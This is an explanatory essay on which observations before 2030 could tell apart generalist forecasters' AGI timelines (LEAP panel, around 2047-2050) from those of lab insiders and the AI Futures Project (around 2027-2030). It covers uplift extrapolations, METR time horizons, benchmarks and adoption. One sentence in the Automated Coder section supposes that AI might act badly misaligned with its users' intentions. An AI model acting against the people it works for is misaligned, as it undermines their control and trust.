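# Near-term observations that would discriminate between generalist and insider AGI timelines

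## Two groups of forecasters and what they predict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Forecasters disagree by about twenty years over when the first will appear. People at or close to the leading AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly expect it within a few years. Forecasters with a record of accuracy across many subjects put it in the late 2040s, and a broad panel of academics, economists, policy specialists and industry staff puts it at mid-century.

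Waiting until 2047 would settle the matter, but too late for anyone who has to plan around the answer. An event before 2030 can help sooner if it is much more likely under one group's view than under the other's. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how far the event should shift opinion. A result that both groups expected equally has a ratio of one and should not change anyone's opinion, however impressive it looks.

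### Generalists and insiders

A generalist forecaster makes forecasts across many subjects and is trusted for a measured record of accuracy, not for work in AI. Superforecasters are the generalists in the top group of a large forecasting tournament or platform. Their record covers fairly short periods. Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The year 2047 is about twenty-five times as far away as 300 days, so this record is some reason to listen to superforecasters about 2047, but not a strong one.

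An insider works at a leading AI laboratory or bases forecasts on close contact with such laboratories. Insiders can see models and internal results before the public does. Many also have a commercial interest in AI. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment strategist Joachim Klement attributes AI specialists' higher hopes for economic growth partly to "talking your own book".

### What the LEAP panel expects

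The fullest record of generalist opinion comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. In its first months the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy and 60 superforecasters, alongside about 1,400 members of the public.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked this panel about AGI. The definition, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives it, has two parts. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent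 human labour. This is a high bar. A system that outdid nine in ten lawyers, programmers and accountants, but fell short in one other desk job, would fail it. (A footnote to the same post words the definition differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. So there is some doubt about exactly which bar the panellists had in mind.)

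The median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panellists will judge AGI to exist by this definition before 2100. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

People who quote these years tend to drop the condition "supposing that it does". Multiplying each year's probability by the experts' 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the typical expert passes even odds only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because they combine medians from separate questions as though one person had given them all. Still, they show that the usual shorthand, "experts say 2050", somewhat overstates the panel's confidence in AGI, and that a typical LEAP expert sees a real chance, about one in five, of AGI within thirteen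 years.

The question also concerned a future vote of the panel, which could come later than AGI itself. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to concede it should answer 2045. An earlier LEAP question had a related problem. The institute asked what share of panellists would describe progress as "rapid" in 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out why these are different quantities, and the institute changed its wording after the criticism. The AGI question is better because panellists do give a probability, but it is the probability that the panel will agree that AGI has arrived.

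### Superforecasters and experts mostly agree

The disagreement over timelines does not seem to be mainly between superforecasters and AI experts, since the two groups gave similar answers to most of the relevant questions in the LEAP survey. Over the first three waves, their answers were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts that bore on the speed of progress. Superforecasters predicted less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%.

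The institute also found few significant differences between the forecasts of experts in different professions. It compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on each question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, not far above the number expected by chance. The industry group included 20 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. That is too few to establish much about what staff at those companies believe, but the result counts against the idea that everyone who works in AI expects AGI soon.

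Superforecasters leaned towards slower progress at first, and Klement reports the same lean in a separate survey that Ezra Karger and colleagues published in 2026. By the spring of that year, however, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', and they also expected AI agents to manage day-long software tasks sooner. In the following wave, from 19 May to 10 June, the two groups were again close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That wave dealt with catastrophic risk, and its highlights contain no new AGI date.

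The wide gap is between this whole panel and the people who run the AI companies. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, wrote that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of what laboratory leaders say about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. But the panel's median doesn't show how much its members differ. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and some panellists hold views close to those of the insiders. One is Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who joined the panel in August 2025. He recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that five months before joining, he had argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

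### What insiders expect

Company leaders' predictions for AGI cluster loosely around the end of this decade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things would exist by 2026 or 2027. At Davos a year later, he said the industry was six to twelve months away from AI that handles most software engineering end to end, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI thought in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious in August 2025, predicting five to ten years, possibly towards the lower end. The far end of his range, 2035, is four years before 2039, the year by which LEAP's median expert gives AGI roughly a one-in-five chance.

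These forecasts are mostly remarks that give a date but no probability, so they are hard to score. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes both dates and probabilities. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His colleague Eli Lifland is a superforecaster who ranked first on the forecasting initiative of RAND, an American research institute, at the time of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Lifland has the credentials of both groups, but his forecast puts him with the insiders, which shows why job titles are a poor guide to who believes what.

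In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. By this they mean that an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group published in a hurry and says its modelling may contain errors, though it doubts that any would overturn the main conclusions.

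That second milestone is the one to compare with LEAP's AGI, since it requires AI to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is if anything a harder test. The AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds before 2028, while LEAP's median expert gives the panel's version of AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Differences in definition can't explain a gap that large, but timing may explain part of it. LEAP's panellists answered in the spring, before the autumn report that most influenced the AI Futures Project. In that report, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Nobody knows whether the report would have changed the panel's answers.

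The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in early 2025, put the decisive acceleration in 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In February 2026 the group judged that progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace in its scenario and moved AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. In August the group described its timelines as "slightly shorter", and in November Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should revise their dates when evidence arrives, and this group explains its reasons each time. But its dates have moved several years later and back again within twelve months, so the 2027 estimate may well change too.

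Some people who take short timelines seriously still think the November update went too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, "but not so far under 50%". He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

### How much the wording matters

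Forecasts define AGI differently, which explains part of the gap in their dates. The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same situation, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that the survey's organisers could not fully explain the 56-year difference. Looser definitions lead to earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai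 mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists. The sample is small, but a fifth of any group of researchers would be unlikely to say that of AGI as LEAP defines it.

LEAP's superforecasters expect AGI in the 2040s, but the crowd on Metaculus, a public platform for forecasts on all sorts of subjects, expects it some fifteen years earlier. About 1,800 people there have answered Anthony's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Their combined estimate was June 2033 in late October 2025, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. It was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026, and August 2032 in an undated copy of Metaculus's question list, also kept by Longterm Wiki. The question's definition of general AI is harder to meet than LEAP's in one respect, because the system must pass a robotics test as well as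 a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation. It is much easier in another, because the system need not outdo top professionals in every desk occupation. The Metaculus crowd is also open to anyone, and people who choose to answer a question about AGI may follow AI more closely than most.

### The measures that both sides use

Because nobody can observe AGI itself yet, the argument runs on stand-ins.

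The most quoted measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That means the model should succeed about four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The same model's 50% horizon is always longer, often several times longer, so comparing one model's 50% figure with another's 80% figure is worthless.

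Other measures start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Any single benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that scores get too high to distinguish the leading models or show whether progress has sped up or stalled. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Low scores are also misleading, and Todd admits that he used to underrate small early gains, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

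The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to avoid the problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, which puts models on a common scale even if they never took the same tests. Points have meaning only on that scale, and the important figure is how many the best model gains in a year.

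The last measure is revenue. AI companies usually report run-rate revenue, which scales up the revenue from a recent period, often a month, to a full year. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion in September 2026, or about $5.4 billion a month. Because Anthropic is growing so fast, it will have earned far less than $65 billion over the previous twelve months, and if its customers leave, it may never earn that much in a year.

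## The insider case for AGI within a few years

The insider case depends on AI taking over the work of improving AI. Astral Codex Ten gave an early version when *AI 2027* came out. Coding agents would become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI would pass human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence would follow by early 2028. Insiders have since changed the dates several times but kept the same steps in the argument.

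### From coding to research

The argument starts from trends that don't depend on feedback. In March 2025 Todd identified four things that were improving AI: pretraining on huge amounts of data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and building software around models so they can act as agents. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 he judged that so far they had.

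If these trends continue, agents will do more and more of the programming at AI companies. Much of AI research is writing software, so this speeds up research directly, but only up to a point. Suppose coding takes half the time on a project, and waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next take the other half. Making the coding 20 times faster cuts the total time to 52.5%, so the project runs about 1.9 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed.

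The argument therefore also depends on AI acquiring research judgement. Insiders often call this "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. It matters because computing power is scarce, and a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. The evidence that AI is acquiring it is thin. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. P-Zero had not published the work when he cited it, and decisions with checkable answers may well be easier than those without.

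Once AI matches the best researchers at both coding and judgement, a company can run as many artificial researchers as its chips allow. They improve the software, the improved software makes them better researchers, and the cycle repeats. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit into 30 months, and progress would accelerate until it reached some physical limit. If each takes 20% longer, progress keeps slowing, and the tenth doubling alone takes 31 months.

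Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. Progress depends on some combination of research talent and computing power, and nobody has seen what happens when there is far more talent than the available computing power can support. He writes that the feedback could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this feedback loop, yet he gives only even odds of AGI by 2034, if AGI means AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. So someone can take the feedback loop seriously without expecting AGI this decade.

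In the boldest version of the argument, the loop has already begun. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration her colleagues measured at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is Alexander's blank spot.

### How the AI Futures Model puts dates on the steps

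The AI Futures Model is the AI Futures Project's attempt to turn this argument into a calculation. Its basic quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for how efficiently the training software uses it. Doubling the efficiency counts the same as doubling the computing power.

At each level of effective compute, the model estimates how much coding work human programmers and AI agents can do together. More coding work and better research judgement make the software improve faster. That raises effective compute, which makes the AI better at both coding and judgement. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a delay to this loop, because a company gets little benefit from a better algorithm until it trains a new AI. The change lowered the model's probability of the very fastest intelligence explosions.

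The first milestone on this path is the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Next come the superhuman AI researcher, AI that can automate all white-collar work, and then superintelligence. The white-collar milestone is the one comparable to LEAP's AGI. An Automated Coder could exist for years without AGI if research judgement proves much harder than coding.

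The dates depend heavily on how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In December 2025, the forecasters estimated this using METR's time horizon. They guessed how long a task an Automated Coder would have to handle, then extended the trend to that length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and perhaps no finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last, and that assumption alone can move the date a long way. The measurement is also becoming less dependable, as the title of METR's November report indicates: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

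So in August the forecasters added two more anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers' work. The other is the revenue of the leading AI company, extrapolated to the level they guess it would reach once coding is automated. Each forecaster runs the model with each of the three anchors and combines the results, giving uplift the most weight.

Their main reason is that the threshold is easier to set for uplift than for time horizons. Kokotajlo puts it at an uplift of 20x, while the full model's median is 32x. In the simple extrapolation below, these are about 0.7 of a doubling apart. With time horizons, requiring an Automated Coder to handle ten-year projects instead of month-long tasks raises the threshold by almost seven doublings. The drawback is that uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon, because it requires estimating how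 fast the same engineers would have been without AI.

### The uplift extrapolation, step by step

The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the calculation uses uplift minus 1, which is the part that AI adds. It assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. The waiting time is then:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

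Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus one, which therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

None of these inputs is well established. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound for present uplift, because a METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought this result was too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in April 2026.

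The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys of its staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to 5 months, partly out of respect for two colleagues who thought growth was slower. He argues, fairly, that steady exaggeration by staff would not change the doubling time, but their enthusiasm may have grown as the models improved. The surveys also used different measures. The earlier figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean.

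The table keeps the target at 20x, starts in mid-August 2026 and varies the other two numbers.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Months to wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | 42 | early 2030 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 66 | early 2032 |

The forecast depends most on the doubling time, because any error in it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. An error in the estimate of present uplift matters less. Starting at 1.2x instead of 2x adds about a year if the doubling time is 5 months.

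Even the most cautious row gives 2032, fifteen years before the superforecasters' median for AGI. Someone who accepts this method but expects AGI in the 2040s must believe either that growth in uplift will slow greatly or that many years will pass between an Automated Coder and AGI.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected, both on METR's tests and in commercial use. Events were also moving at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. The group gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation of their own work. If nobody at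 those companies believed it possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least slight evidence for it.

The August update brought Kokotajlo's median forward to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Halstead gave January 2029 in his first published forecast. Kokotajlo's date is six months earlier than the simple extrapolation from his own numbers, partly because uplift in the full model grows faster as AI gets close to automating all coding. He also drew on the other anchors and on the pace of events compared with *AI 2027*.

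The medians don't show how unsure these forecasters were. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and another 10% that it would not arrive until after October 2070. Halstead's equivalent dates were January 2027 and January 2050. Only Kokotajlo had a narrow range, from January 2027 to April 2030. All of these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back.

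Lifland lengthened the model's dates because he expects it to contain undiscovered mistakes. The group's previous model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, and he now thinks his own later guess of 2030 was more accurate. He also worries that the model in effect assumes training data will improve in step with algorithms. Progress would be slower if companies could not fully rely on AI-generated data.

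Halstead worries instead that AI might become technically able to write almost any code while remaining too unreliable or too badly aligned with its users' intentions to work alone. Past uplift figures already reflect some of that problem, but if reliability improves more slowly than technical skill, the problem will limit uplift more and more. He cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

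### Whether three anchors are three pieces of evidence

Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors "gave basically the same answer, independently", which made him slightly more confident. The anchors do use different inputs, and METR's tests, staff surveys and company accounts can each be wrong even if the others are right.

But every anchor also requires a guess about the level the trend must reach and how fast it will get there, and Kokotajlo made all of those guesses. He had been publishing dates for the automation of coding for more than a year, so he knew roughly what answer to expect. For uplift, he chose a doubling time of 5 months where the surveys suggested 3.5, which moved the simple estimate from November 2027 to May 2028. For revenue, the group assumed five- to sevenfold growth a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. Both choices are defensible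 and make the forecast more cautious, but they also show how much judgement can change each result.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but they concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift numbers. Kokotajlo counts the comparison with *AI 2027* as a further point of agreement, but that comparison starts from a schedule he helped to write.

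The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. It mainly shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs about time horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other. The three forecasters used the same model, yet their medians were more than two years apart. It would be a better test if people with no stake in the answer chose the thresholds before seeing any dates.

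### The November revision

The next real test came within three months, and the model did badly because it had predicted progress that was too slow. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

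This is a different quantity from coding uplift and a more impressive one, because engineers can work many times faster while overall progress speeds up much less, as the research project example showed. A 1.7x acceleration of everything, including the parts that wait on computing power, would mean AI was already helping well beyond coding.

The group then estimated in several ways when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters handled uncertainty. Extending the share of research work that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending self-reported gains in staff productivity gave mid-2028. The existing model gave February 2027 when the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7x acceleration in November, and a later date when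 the futures also had to match a 1.2x acceleration in May.

These estimates depend even more on shared evidence than the August anchors did, since several start from the same METR finding about one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. Outsiders therefore cannot check the part of the argument that matters most for whether the acceleration will continue.

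Contrary evidence also comes from inside another laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. That is fast growth, but people remain central to the work, and the success rate was only 25% for programming the code that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart would suggest.

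Lifland and colleagues examined why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. If METR is right, deferring to colleagues contributed to the miss. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was one of the two people whose doubts persuaded Kokotajlo to use a longer doubling time. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

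### What this view predicts for 2027, 2028 and 2029

The main prediction for 2027 is the superhuman AI researcher in the November forecast. Coding uplift should give an earlier signal. On Kokotajlo's August numbers, it would be about 3x at the end of 2026, 5x in mid-2027 and 11x at the end of 2027. On the most cautious row of the table, it would be only 1.6x at the end of 2027, so even a rough measurement could distinguish the two forecasts.

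The slower extrapolations reach their milestones in 2028. The simple uplift model puts the Automated Coder in May, and the extension of staff productivity puts the superhuman researcher at about the same time. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the November forecast is too confident about 2027, but he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had slowed development down and there was still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

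*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive by the middle of 2029 if events kept to 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push that date back, before counting any help from AI. If 2030 began without even an Automated Coder, that would be strong evidence against the November forecast, unless governments or companies had deliberately slowed development, and weaker evidence against the August ones. Lifland gave that outcome about a 50% chance, Halstead 40%, and Kokotajlo a little over 10%. It would favour Lifland's August forecast over Kokotajlo's by a likelihood ratio of roughly four to one.

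## The generalist case for AGI in the 2040s or later

Generalist forecasters expect AI to become very good at programming soon. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, but the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047. Insiders tend to think the step from capable coding agents to AGI will take a few years at most, whereas the superforecasters' medians put the two about nineteen years apart. The generalist case consists mostly of reasons to expect that step to take so long.

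### Why good test scores may not add up to a good worker

A benchmark problem usually comes with clear instructions, all the material needed to solve it and a checkable answer. Office work often lacks all of these. An accountant has to find out which records are missing, work out what the client wants and notice that last year's figures were wrong before starting the part of the job that resembles a benchmark problem. AI could therefore saturate every accounting benchmark and still be a poor accountant. Murphy and colleagues quote a LEAP panellist who gave this as a reason for doubting company leaders' dates: "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it."

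A jump in a benchmark score can also exaggerate progress. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately, and accepts that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But according to a note below the post, the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number of problems solved by at least one model from three to five. The improvement was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, though the forecast was still much too low.

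Learning on the job is a harder problem for AI. By their sixth month, new employees seldom repeat the mistakes they made in their first. A language model finishes its training before customers get it, and it keeps what it learns at work mostly as notes it can reread. If better notes and frequent retraining are enough, ordinary engineering will solve this. Otherwise, it will take a new method, and nobody can reliably predict when one will be discovered. Many LEAP panellists who expected slow progress wrote that AI would need a "massive paradigm shift" to do much better, and they did not think one was near.

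This argument has done badly in mathematics. One mathematician on the panel was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". By September 2026 models had nearly saturated FrontierMath, and the methods that Todd listed in 2025 were still producing gains. But computers can often check answers in mathematics, so one would expect existing methods to work best there. The argument could still hold for jobs in which success takes months to judge.

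### How the last tasks hold back the rest

LEAP's definition of AGI covers every desk occupation, so the date of AGI depends on whichever occupation AI masters last. If ten independent obstacles remain and each has a 90% chance of being overcome by 2035, the chance that all ten are overcome by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Someone can therefore be optimistic about every obstacle and still expect AGI after 2035.

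That calculation overstates the generalists' case, because the obstacles are surely related. An AI that learned on the job as well as people do might overcome most of them at once. Insiders would add that automated researchers could work on the rest.

The usual reply is that speeding up most of a process makes the slow parts matter more. One LEAP panellist pointed out that if world trade grew enormously, a blockage in the Suez Canal would cost far more than it does now. The economy may contain thousands of similar bottlenecks that nobody will notice until everything around them speeds up. Other panellists thought that energy, the cost of computing power or a shortage of good training data would slow AI progress itself. These objections to the insider case are stronger because they apply to the feedback loop, not only to what happens after it.

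### Why firms may adopt AI slowly

The best-known argument about adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. (Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP paper.) They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and firms to change how they work. The later stages depend on habits, institutions and laws, so they can take decades even if invention is quick. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around electric power.

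LEAP's panellists described similar obstacles. AI is unreliable, many regulations predate it, and companies often have to redesign their computer systems and working routines to use it. The employees who would do this work may fear that AI will replace them, and so have little reason to hurry. At the end of 2030, the panel will vote on which of nine such barriers slowed adoption.

However, slow adoption does not imply late AGI. LEAP's definition requires a system to be on sale at a tolerable price, but does not require anyone to buy it. A company could release AGI in 2029 even if most offices didn't use it until 2035. Adoption affects the date only indirectly, because AI companies learn what jobs involve from their customers and pay for new models partly out of revenue. One panellist thought that large systems take more than four or five years to change, except in a world with strong AGI,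 which the panellist said would not arrive by 2030. This view is reasonable, but it assumes that AGI will be late and gives no evidence for it.

The argument from adoption is much better at explaining why generalists expect modest economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. The median superforecaster predicted that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2020s. When asked to suppose that AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the same group gave a median of only 3.7%, and 4% for the late 2040s. On this view, AI could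 overtake human professionals without greatly changing the growth figures.

### What the panel expects by 2030

The table gives the median LEAP expert's forecasts for 2030. The rows on data centres and company value come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of November and December 2025, and the other rows come from the earlier surveys that Murphy and colleagues describe.

| Measure | Starting point | Forecast for 2030 |
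|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024) | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% |
| US electricity used for AI | about 1% | 7% |
| Yearly private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion (2024) | $260 billion |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts |
| Value per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million (autumn 2025) | $20 million |
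| Number of US white-collar jobs | level of January 2025 | 2% higher |

This is fast growth by the standards of most industries, but far short of the insiders' predictions. The forecast for company value implies growth of about 7% a year. If AI took over most of the work at these companies before 2030, their value per employee would probably rise much faster, unless investors had already overpaid. The experts also expected white-collar employment to keep growing, though more slowly than the 6.8% implied by the recent trend.

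The work-hours forecast may be too low because of the way the institute asked for it. Panellists saw a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study whose later version implies about 4.1%. A panellist who wrote 18% was therefore predicting ninefold growth in AI use, but the same answer is only about fourfold growth from the revised figure. Nobody knows how many panellists would have answered differently had they seen the revised figure, but people often anchor their forecasts on the number in front of them. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving a median forecast of 9% or less and another quarter giving 30% or more.

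Superforecasters were more doubtful than experts about driverless vehicles, expecting them to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts expected 20%. But they were more optimistic about drug discovery, so they were not pessimistic about everything to do with AI. The median superforecaster thought that drugs discovered with AI would make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the median expert said 25%.

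Neither group expected tiny companies run largely by AI to become common soon. In the 2025 survey, the institute asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033. Both gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027. The experts also expected people with a year's experience or less to still make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies in 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some attributed the decline to AI and others to the wider economy.

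### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's most quoted forecast about 2030 is also its most disputed. The institute described three levels that AI might reach by the end of that year:

- With slow progress, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
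- With rapid progress, it outdoes every freelance programmer and paralegal, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and cuts years of research to months or days. Robots can also help in any home or factory.

All three descriptions concern what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it.

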